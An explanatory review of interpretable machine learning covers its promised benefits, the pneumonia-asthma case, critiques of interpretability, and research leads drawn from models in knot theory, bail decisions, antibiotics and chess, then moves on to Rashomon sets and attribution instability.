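# Benefits promised for interpretable machine learning: causal discovery, lower technical debt and adaptive constraints

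## What interpretable machine learning is, and the three benefits promised

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to build predictive models that people can understand, and how to explain models that they can't. Its advocates usually appeal to trust and fairness, arguing that a patient, defendant or regulator should be able to see why a model gave its answer. They also promise three benefits to the people who build and use the models. They say an interpretable model will help researchers find patterns worth testing on other evidence, and may even help them discover causes. They say it will cost less to maintain, because engineers can find its faults, and will help developers see which constraints they should have put on training.

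Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each of which pairs an input (a patient's age, test results and medical history, say) with the correct output (whether the patient died). A training algorithm then searches a family of possible models for the one with the smallest average error. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

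(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where m is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, h is the model, and L measures the size of an error. Developers then check the winning model on examples they held back. Nothing in the formula rewards a model for being readable, or for relying on causes instead of coincidences. Zachary Lipton, in the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier might learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it would do well on the held-back pictures too, because they come from the same collection.

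### Readable models, and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a small example, a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use for the same prediction, which needs more than 130 factors.

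A generalised additive model can hold much more detail and still be readable. Its prediction is a sum of one curve per input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve for one input, which the algorithm fits to the data. The age curve, for example, shows how the model uses age. When the model predicts a probability p, the score is usually the log odds, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 means 50%, a score of −2.2 means about 10%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

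Deep neural networks have no such readable form, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a few active features at a time, hoping that people can name many of them. The word "interpretation" covers any human-readable statement about what a model has learned or uses, whether someone reads it directly off the model or gets it from a post-hoc method.

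Rudin thinks the two routes are far from equal. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model everywhere, the model would be redundant, so in practice the explanation must be wrong somewhere. It can also match the model's outputs while using quite different inputs. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

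### The pneumonia study

A medical case often cited in this literature illustrates all three promised benefits. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project across several institutions that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers also trained a rule-based learner, which was less accurate but easy to read, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

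*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors explained that hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and that the aggressive treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017), in lecture slides, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but the 2015 paper tests neither. Lipton (2016), in the first version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retold the doctors' explanation as fact; the 2018 version adds "Presumably".

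The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent asthmatics home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The team knew several ways to fix the neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma input, but chose logistic regression because nobody could tell what else the network had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the network had learned to associate pregnancy with a lower risk from pneumonia. The logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

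Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The dataset held 14,199 patients, each described by 46 features, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model, a GA²M, adds terms for some pairs of inputs, which readers can view as heat maps. The method first fits a curve for each input, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much they explain of what the curves miss, and keeps the best few, in this case ten. The finished model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the readable model came close to them.

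This model had learned the asthma pattern too, but here the pattern was one graph among 56. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it does not bias the average prediction, because the method centres every graph on zero. They report no test of the repaired model. The usual test, on held-back patients, would have shown little about whether the repair worked, because those with asthma had received the same aggressive care as the ones in the training data.

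On the curve for age, predicted risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. The jump at 67 might come from retirement, which brings changes in activity and health insurance. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an artefact, as the error bars there are wide. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appear to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. These patterns are leads for research, a modest form of the promised discovery. In a section headed "Correlation Does Not Imply Causation", the researchers warn that some of the curves would change if the model were retrained with other inputs added or removed.

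The heart-rate curve shows how interpretability can lower technical debt. Its odd shape led the researchers to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently treated rates in this range as normal and entered them as zero, the value recorded for 91% of the patients. If an engineer had later connected the model to a monitor that reports real heart rates, the model would have received values from a range missing from its training data.

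The age curve dips after 100, where there are very few patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) lists a monotonicity constraint as a fix, so that predicted risk never falls as age rises. This is sensible if the dip is noise. But according to a footnote in the 2015 paper, the dip might reflect a rare group of people whose genes help them survive into old age, in which case the constraint would erase a research lead. The right reading of a curve can also depend on the user. In the same slides, Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under existing care, but in need of repair for a doctor deciding on treatment.

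Model size is also a limit. The same paper applies the method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features per patient and more than 4,000 terms in the model. Caruana and colleagues show the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients rather than going through the whole model. This explains those three predictions well, but it is a poor way to find a fault nobody suspects.

### Who promised what

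The hope of finding causes is the oldest of the three, and the one that the people who described it trusted least. Lipton surveyed the reasons researchers gave in papers for wanting interpretability and found that people ask for an interpretation when the training objective differs from their real aim. Causality is one such aim. Researchers train models on associations and hope that reading the models will help them form hypotheses for scientists to test. Another aim is what Lipton calls informativeness. A doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little from only the name of a conference, because the student cannot combine it with anything they already know. Lipton was reporting these hopes more than endorsing them. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and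 immune deficiency, so even a model with one number per input can mislead its reader.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but no one can do the same for a consideration that the objective leaves out, such as whether patients will stick to their treatment when a clinical system aims only at cholesterol control. Scientific understanding is incomplete in the same sense, because nobody can write down "knowledge" as a quantity to maximise; the best one can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where the problem is well studied or mistakes have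 minor consequences, as in sorting post by postal code.

Their paper also briefly mentions the maintenance promise. Its opening paragraph lists "avoiding technical debt" among the things people want from machine learning besides accuracy, and cites Sculley and colleagues. They had borrowed the term from software engineering, where it means the future maintenance work created by choosing a quick solution now. The paragraph presents interpretability as a fallback for checking all such criteria, without an explanation of how it would reduce technical debt.

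Rudin comes closer to a mechanism, and names troubleshooting and high-stakes decisions as the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable model. An engineer who pairs an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Rudin's evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The large gains came when the team read the results, corrected the data, dropped false assumptions about where the data came from, and trained again. This first-hand account is believable, but no second team worked on the same grid with opaque models and ordinary data checks.

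Varshney and Alemzadeh argued for constraints on safety grounds. Engineers prefer to exclude a hazard from a design altogether, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. In machine learning, one such hazard is a pattern in the training data that will not continue. At IBM, they found such a pattern while predicting which employees would resign. Some of the predictive features traced back to contracts that required staff of newly acquired companies to stay for a fixed time. People who can read a model can notice such a feature and exclude it. Since ordinary training does not aim at readable or causal models, they conclude that developers need extra constraints to get them, which may reduce accuracy on familiar data. They do not accept post-hoc explanation of a complicated model as a substitute.

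Reading an interpretable model is supposed to show people what to constrain. Here, "adaptive constraint" means a constraint on training that developers add or revise after reading an interpretation of the model; it is not an established term. This differs from the constraints developers often impose so that people can read the model, which the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) counts among the field's open technical problems for additive models. The closest match to adaptive constraints in recent work is probably the "dynamically refined constraints" of *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026). In its case study, work on a model of auditors' judgements exposed an ambiguity between short-term cash risk and long-term financial sustainability, and the experts rewrote their criteria for the next round. The resemblance is only partial, because the changes were to the criteria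 and supporting data and followed the experts' review of the results.

### An objection, and three tests

Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability deserves this much attention. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as justification or non-discrimination. When other means exist, as they often do, someone who insists on interpretation has mistaken one possible solution for the problem. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, draws from it the further point that a causal account of how a network reached an output need not justify the output, any more than a report on someone's neurons justifies their opinion. Krishnan does not ask anyone to abandon the concept.

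*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2021) answers the complaint about meaning. It attributes much of the confusion to writers who treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing, and it defines interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation. But better definitions don't address the complaint about means and ends. If a hospital wants to avoid sending asthmatics home, it matters little whether it does so by interpreting a model or in some other way.

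Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, respond to that part of the challenge and cite Krishnan among those who have raised it. They propose judging interpretability work by the actions it makes possible outside interpretability research. They define an action as a decision that people "would not have taken" without the insight, and they rate work by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been validated. By that standard, the asthma repair is very concrete but hardly validated. Orgad and colleagues concede much of the challenge. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. They still maintain that ordinary evaluation detects failures without explaining them, and that an explanation narrows down the possible fixes. They also accept exploratory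 work with no immediate use.

Krishnan's objection and this reply agree on more than they dispute, since both put the goal first. Together they suggest three questions to ask whenever someone credits an interpretation with a benefit:

1. Is the interpretation true of the model?
2. Did the gain depend on the interpretation?
3. Did it beat the best alternative?

A statement about an additive model is almost automatically true, because the curve a person reads is the curve the model uses. A statement about a neural network needs evidence. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to intervene on the parts of the network that an explanation names, and to check that the predicted changes follow while unrelated behaviour stays the same. The pneumonia story lacks this evidence, because the researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule from a different model, the rule-based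 learner. The 2015 paper asserts that the networks had "certainly" learned the rule, and the 2017 slides have "probably".

A decision depended on an interpretation if people would have decided differently without it. The choice of logistic regression in the 1990s seems to have depended on a readable rule, since the network's accuracy gave no cause for alarm. The 2015 additive model deserves more credit for revealing the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, which the original project had missed, than for the asthma pattern, which researchers already knew to look for.

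The hardest test is comparison with alternatives. Orgad and colleagues call skipping it "grading on a curve", meaning that interpretability methods are compared only with one another. If the 1990s team had trained only neural networks, a table of death rates for patients with and without each recorded condition would still have shown asthmatics dying less often, and the doctors could have objected to the table as they did to the rule. A histogram would have exposed the missing heart rates. The jump in risk at age 67 is a better candidate for something only the fitted curve would reveal. The project's medical experts had divided age into bands for their own models, and a table built on those bands would have hidden the jump inside the band from 64 to 68.

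## How a model's pattern becomes a research lead

Caruana and colleagues suggested a reason for the jump in predicted risk at age 67 but did not test it, so the jump remained a lead. Researchers who have gone further mostly follow the same steps. They train a model to predict something, then check that it beats chance on examples not used in training and that it relies on more than the already known variables. Then they work out what the model uses, in terms a person can understand, turn that into a hypothesis, and test it on separate evidence.

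Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, illustrate the idea with convex solids such as cubes and pyramids. Suppose a mathematician suspects that the number of faces depends on a solid's other measurements, and trains a model on the number of vertices, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area. The model should predict well, and a feature attribution should show that volume and surface area don't matter. What remains is Euler's formula:

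faces = edges − vertices + 2

Euler's formula relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron, so a cube with 12 edges and 8 vertices must have 6 faces. Older methods could also recover this formula from data. Davies and colleagues propose their approach for relations with many more inputs or more complicated shapes. They add that a failed prediction proves little, since the pattern may exist but be too complicated for the model, and that a successful one holds only for the kind of examples the researchers sampled.

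Good prediction doesn't always lead to a hypothesis. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, cite a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, in which a neural network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians did. The X-rays must therefore show physical defects that medicine does not yet understand, but the study could not isolate them. Ludwig and Mullainathan want hypotheses in words because people can apply them to new settings. The hypothesis that skin colour affects whom judges jail, unlike a score that nobody can explain, prompts researchers to ask whether skin colour also affects whom the police stop, and whether that effect weakens at night, when officers see skin colour less easily.

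*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) reviews findings that people have drawn from interpretations, such as genetic markers of disease, and reports that few researchers discuss or carry out validation of them. An interpretation is harder to check than a prediction because there are no held-back answers to compare it with. If it comes from a post-hoc explanation, the explanation must closely match the model, and the model must closely match the process that produced the data. The pattern may also change when someone retrains the model. Allen and colleagues nevertheless see no general reason to prefer readable models for discovery, as long as the interpretation is accurate. Rudin is stricter about post-hoc explanations, but the more relaxed view is reasonable for discovery because a wrong lead usually results in a failed test, while a wrong explanation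 in court can send someone to prison.

### A theorem about knots

Pure mathematics offers the clearest case because a proof can settle whether a lead was right. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and definite lengths. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. The two kinds come from quite different branches of mathematics, but Davies and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, suspected an undiscovered relation between them.

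They computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80. A neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units then learned to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right for 78% of held-back knots, against a baseline of 25%, and never missed by more than 2. To see which inputs mattered, the team calculated for each one

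rᵢ = (1/|X|) · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all knots in the dataset X, xᵢ is the input in question, and L is the network's error. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that input changes the error a lot. Three inputs stood out, and a second network that used only those three did as well as the first.

All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. This surface is a torus, which unrolls into a parallelogram. One side has length λ and runs along the knot. The other side circles the tube, and mathematicians write it as a complex number μ, whose real part shows how far the parallelogram leans. At this point the mathematicians took over and combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

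slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope is zero for a rectangle and moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans. It turned out to be close to twice the signature, and a linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper with the proofs, gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i. Its slope is about −18.6 and its signature is −8, so the slope differs from twice the signature, −16, by about 2.6.

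The team first conjectured that the volume limits the size of the miss:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · vol + c₂

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that are the same for every knot. The conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it. To find counterexamples, the mathematicians generated about 36,000 unusual knots by closing up braids, and some of these knots violated the conjecture.

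The companion paper shows why. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. When q is large, the slope falls by about 9q and twice the signature falls by about 8q. The gap between them therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Ordinary samples of knots had given no hint of this. The theorem that replaced the conjecture is

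|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

where inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop. Heavily twisted knots have such loops, so the theorem allows them a larger gap. The injectivity radius was among the next most important inputs in the network's attributions, so the interpretation may have helped with the repair as well as with the first guess. The largest value of c that any knot in the data required was 0.234, and the team suggests that 0.3 may be enough for all knots.

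In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) divides the project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Those two steps showed that the signature was predictable and narrowed about a dozen inputs to three. People chose the inputs, defined the slope, made and refuted the first conjecture, and proved the second. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that conventional statistics would probably have worked as well, since there were few inputs, only three of them mattered, and the data covered nearly three million knots. This is plausible, but neither Davis nor the original team reports trying it. A linear regression on the raw inputs might well have missed a relation that divides by |μ|², although statisticians have more flexible tools.

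*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive product of machine learning in knot theory, and compares it to the four colour theorem, which showed that computers could help to prove theorems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the case as a step-by-step example of how to turn a model's output into a conjecture. Davis questions how much credit the network deserves, though not the mathematics, and points out that everyone involved had a reason to exaggerate the network's role, since the results owed their fame to AI. Even on Davis's account, interpreting the network narrowed the inputs to three. This led the mathematicians to plot the signature against the real part of μ, and they say the plot led them to the slope.

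### A conjecture that outlived the experiment

The same team tried the method on a problem where the network contributed more. The symmetric group S_N contains every way of reordering N items. For suitable pairs of orderings, mathematicians can draw a graph, called a Bruhat interval, of the steps that lead from one to the other. They can also calculate a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which matters in the theory of symmetry. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the unlabelled graph determines the polynomial, but nobody knew how to calculate the polynomial from the graph. The graphs for nine items can have 362,880 nodes, which makes it hard to develop an intuition for them.

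Davies and colleagues collected 24,322 graphs and trained a neural network on 80% of them to predict the polynomial's coefficients. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. When they gave the network a smaller part of each graph, as earlier mathematical work had suggested, accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%. They then selected the nodes to which the predictions were most sensitive and counted each kind of step between them. Swaps involving the first or last item appeared more often than expected by chance, and again when the team retrained the network ten times. The training data did not include the labels that identify these swaps, and the mathematicians had not expected the swaps to matter.

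This observation led the mathematicians to split each graph into a hypercube, which is a cube generalised to any number of dimensions, and a graph from the next smaller symmetric group. They proved a formula that gives the polynomial from these two parts. But the proof covers only one standard way of splitting the graph. Two graphs that look the same without labels can have different standard splits, so the proof does not settle the conjecture from the 1980s. The team therefore conjectured that the formula works for every hypercube split. They checked this by computer for about three million graphs from symmetric groups on up to seven items, and for more than 130,000 from those on eight and nine.

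Mathematicians have since followed up the lead. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024) describes a "surge of work" on these splits. It proves the new conjecture for graphs that start from the original, unshuffled order, the first non-trivial class for which it was proved. Zannoni (2026), in *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*, proves a conjecture of the same kind for all standard splits, and therefore for every graph whose splits are all standard. The conjecture from the 1980s was still open when Zannoni's paper appeared in May 2026. By then, a rival approach called flipclasses had settled it for symmetric groups when the two orderings are at most ten steps apart.

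Davis accepts that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here, because the graphs are enormous and their relation to the polynomials is complex. But the network needed a lot of help from mathematicians, who designed it to resemble known methods of calculating the polynomials and chose which parts of the graphs to try. Davis would like to know how many such experiments the team ran and how many succeeded. Without those numbers, it is hard to say how much searching the network saved.

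### Judges and mug shots

A hypothesis about human behaviour cannot be proved mathematically, so the later steps matter more. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked why American judges jail some defendants before trial and release others. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. They used arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to January 2020, with 22,696 cases for training and 9,604 for validation. They set aside another 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the article. In the validation cases, judges jailed 23.3% of defendants.

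A neural network that used only the defendant's mug shot predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.625. Adding a second model, based on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, raised this to 0.780. Guessing scores 0.5, so the photograph alone accounted for 0.125 of the 0.280 above chance, or about 45% of the predictable part. Measured by the share of variation explained, the figure is about 27%. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

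The network might simply have rediscovered known biases. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also asked people to guess which of two defendants, matched for gender, race and age, the judge had jailed. The guesses were meant to capture anything people can recognise in a face but can't put into words. They were right 51.4% of the time. Together with age, gender and race, the ratings and guesses explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. A defendant whose predicted risk of jail was 10 points higher was about 7 points more likely to be jailed, and still about 6 points more likely after the researchers controlled for all these factors.

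To test whether the face is a fair sign of danger, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared how strongly judges responded to the network's score and to predicted rearrest risk. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, each unit of the score would have to correspond to 1.14 units of rearrest. Among released defendants, it corresponded to 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among jailed defendants, but the relation would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake.

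The researchers next had to find out what the network had learned. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most, did not help. One made for a network that predicts age highlighted almost the whole face, and such maps do not show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction. The researchers therefore trained a generative network to produce realistic mug shots, and adjusted artificial faces step by step so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13% for one face and 41% for the other. To test the method, they made pairs that differed in predicted age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

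For the real task, 54 participants each saw 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention, and learned after each pair whether they had chosen correctly. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person was. Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately left this step to the participants, because researchers can read their own ideas into pictures. A separate group of 343 people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

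The researchers repeated the process to find a second feature. They retrained the network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, made new pairs, and showed them to 52 people. About 22% of the comments described a fuller or heavier face. Both features predicted judges' decisions. A one-standard-deviation increase in grooming was associated with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and the same increase in facial heaviness with a rate 2.8 points lower. The main findings held up in the cases the researchers had set aside.

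These are real leads, though smaller than the network's 20-point gap might suggest. The two new features and all the known ones together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so people have yet to name most of what it uses. When the researchers include heaviness of face, the known traits and people's guesses, the estimate for grooming falls by half and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Setting cases aside guards against a fluke in the data, but those cases came from the same county, so they provide little evidence about judges elsewhere.

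Ludwig and Mullainathan leave it to later research to establish whether grooming changes a judge's decision. They did run one experiment in which participants played the judge and saw criminal records next to randomly altered photographs. Participants were more likely to jail people with thinner or less groomed faces. Because the experiment changed the faces directly, it is better evidence of a cause than the court records, but the participants were not judges.

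The study also includes a partial comparison with people who did not have the interpretation. The researchers interviewed 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, they mentioned no aspect of appearance except race. They then looked at pairs of real mug shots, guessed whom the judge had jailed, and said what they thought mattered. A few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses on these pairs were about as accurate as the network's predictions. But the two seemed to draw on different information, because together they explained about twice as much as either alone. So experienced people who looked at the raw photographs did not readily arrive at the same hypotheses.

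The rise from 51.4% on real photographs to 67% on artificial ones is weaker evidence. Participants had to match a judge's decision when they saw real photographs, but the network's own prediction when they saw artificial ones. Even the network predicts judges' decisions poorly, so the artificial photographs came with an easier question as well as being clearer. A fairer test would have one group write hypotheses from real photographs and another from artificial pairs, then count how many of each group's hypotheses predict judges' decisions in new cases.

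### From molecules to mice

In drug discovery, an experiment can test a lead directly. Wong, Zheng and colleagues, in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published in December 2023, wanted to find whole families of antibiotics instead of single compounds. The numbers show how the search narrowed:

- They measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds, and how toxic these were to human cells.
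- They used graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to search more than 12 million compounds, according to Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a research briefing.
- They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory.
- One structural class worked against MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and against enterococci that resist vancomycin. In mice, it reduced the number of bacteria in MRSA infections of the skin and thigh.

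The networks' predictions made it possible to search 12 million compounds, more than any laboratory could test, and this did not require interpreting the networks. Interpreting them yielded what Wong and colleagues call rationales, the parts of a molecule that account for its high predicted activity. Compounds that share a rationale may form a class, and chemists can test that hypothesis by trying several of them.

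The tested compounds that worked against *S. aureus* were concentrated in the classes that came from the rationales. This comes closer to testing the interpretation than anything in the knot project, because meaningless rationales should not have grouped the active compounds together. It does not show that rationales work better than a simpler approach, such as grouping the highest-scoring compounds by ordinary chemical similarity and testing the largest groups.

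The rationale identifies part of the molecule but doesn't explain how the molecule kills bacteria. Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* quotes Wong as saying there is "pretty strong evidence" that the class disrupts the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane that helps power the cell. It seems to do this without much damage to the membranes of human cells. The team shared its findings with the nonprofit Phare Bio, which planned to analyse the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use. The lead had by then passed tests in mice, but many compounds that do so never become medicines.

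### Teaching people what a model knows

A model may also have a skill that people lack, in which case the lead is something people could learn. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the network of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, for directions of activity that correspond to chess concepts. They found new concepts that human players could learn. Orgad and colleagues cite this work as an example of concrete, well-validated interpretability research.

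The test is whether players choose better moves in positions they have not seen before. This avoids a difficulty in the mug-shot study, because nobody has to find the right words for the concept as long as players can use it. But strong players may improve just by studying a much stronger player's moves, so to show that the concepts helped, the test still needs a second group that spends the same time on AlphaZero's games without the concepts.

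## Why equally good models and methods suggest different leads

A research lead depends on which model someone happened to train and which method they used to interpret it. If another model predicts just as well from different inputs, the lead may be due to chance in training. If two explanation methods produce conflicting results for the same model, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

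### Many models for the same data

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study every model that predicts well instead of only the winner. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. In symbols:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models. The loss is a model's expected error on new cases, and ε is a margin that the researcher chooses. Fisher and colleagues measure this margin from a reference model, f_ref, that they fix in advance, because nobody knows which model in the class is best. No reference model in the class can have a lower loss than the best model, so the set always includes every model whose loss is within ε of the best model's.

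A small invented example shows how much the models in such a set can differ. Suppose two genes, A and B, are nearly always active together. Researchers measure each gene's activity on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.99. The severity of a disease equals the average of the two plus random noise with variance 0.25. Now consider the models

prediction = w · A + (1 − w) · B

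A − B has a variance of only 0.02, so the expected squared error is

0.25 + 0.02 · (w − 0.5)²

The best model weights the genes equally and has an error of 0.25. Models that use only gene A (w = 1) or only gene B (w = 0) each have an error of 0.255. If the best model is the reference and the margin is 0.005, every model with w from 0 to 1 belongs to the Rashomon set. With 200 test patients, the sampling error in comparing the best model with either single-gene model would be about as large as the difference between them. Yet a biologist would plan experiments on gene A or gene B depending on which single-gene model they read. Lopsided models like these are common in practice. As Allen and colleagues point out, the Lasso, a popular method that pushes many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep only one of several highly correlated inputs.

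To measure how much a model depends on an input, Fisher and colleagues shuffle that input's values among the cases and compare the errors:

model reliance = error with the input shuffled / error with the original data

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input, and a value of 2 means shuffling the input doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set. In the example, reliance on gene A is 8.8 for the model that uses only A, 3.0 for the model with equal weights, and 1 for the model that uses only B. The range therefore runs from 1 to 8.8, which would show a researcher that the data do not single out gene A.

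If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input, and the lead is much stronger. If the highest value is close to 1, researchers can drop the input with little loss of accuracy. When the range is wide, they can check for redundancy by shuffling gene A only among patients with the same activity in gene B. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the A-only model's reliance then drops from 8.8 to about 1.08, because gene A adds almost no information beyond what gene B provides. This conditional version is harder to estimate from real data because exact matches may be rare.

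Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that ProPublica alleged depends on race. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they trained flexible models to reproduce its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and allowed a margin of about 10%. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. A model can therefore reproduce the scores fairly well without race or sex, but not without the other three inputs. These ranges cover COMPAS only if the model class contains a good model that relies on the inputs as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues also warn that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates are unequal. Their result supports Rudin's complaint that one linear model could not show what COMPAS uses,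 but it does not rule out that COMPAS depends on race.

The range also depends on the class of models. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues used linear models to study increasingly curved relations. Their intervals remained trustworthy under moderate curvature but failed when it was stronger. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer. Fisher and colleagues could not calculate the range for neural networks and left that as an open problem.

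*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, using the proof checker Lean, that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. In the two-gene example, a faithful ranking puts A above B for one single-gene model and B above A for the other, so it changes when someone retrains. If the ranking keeps the same order for both models, it is wrong about one of them. Researchers can avoid both problems by declaring a tie, but then the ranking is incomplete.

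### Different explanations of one model

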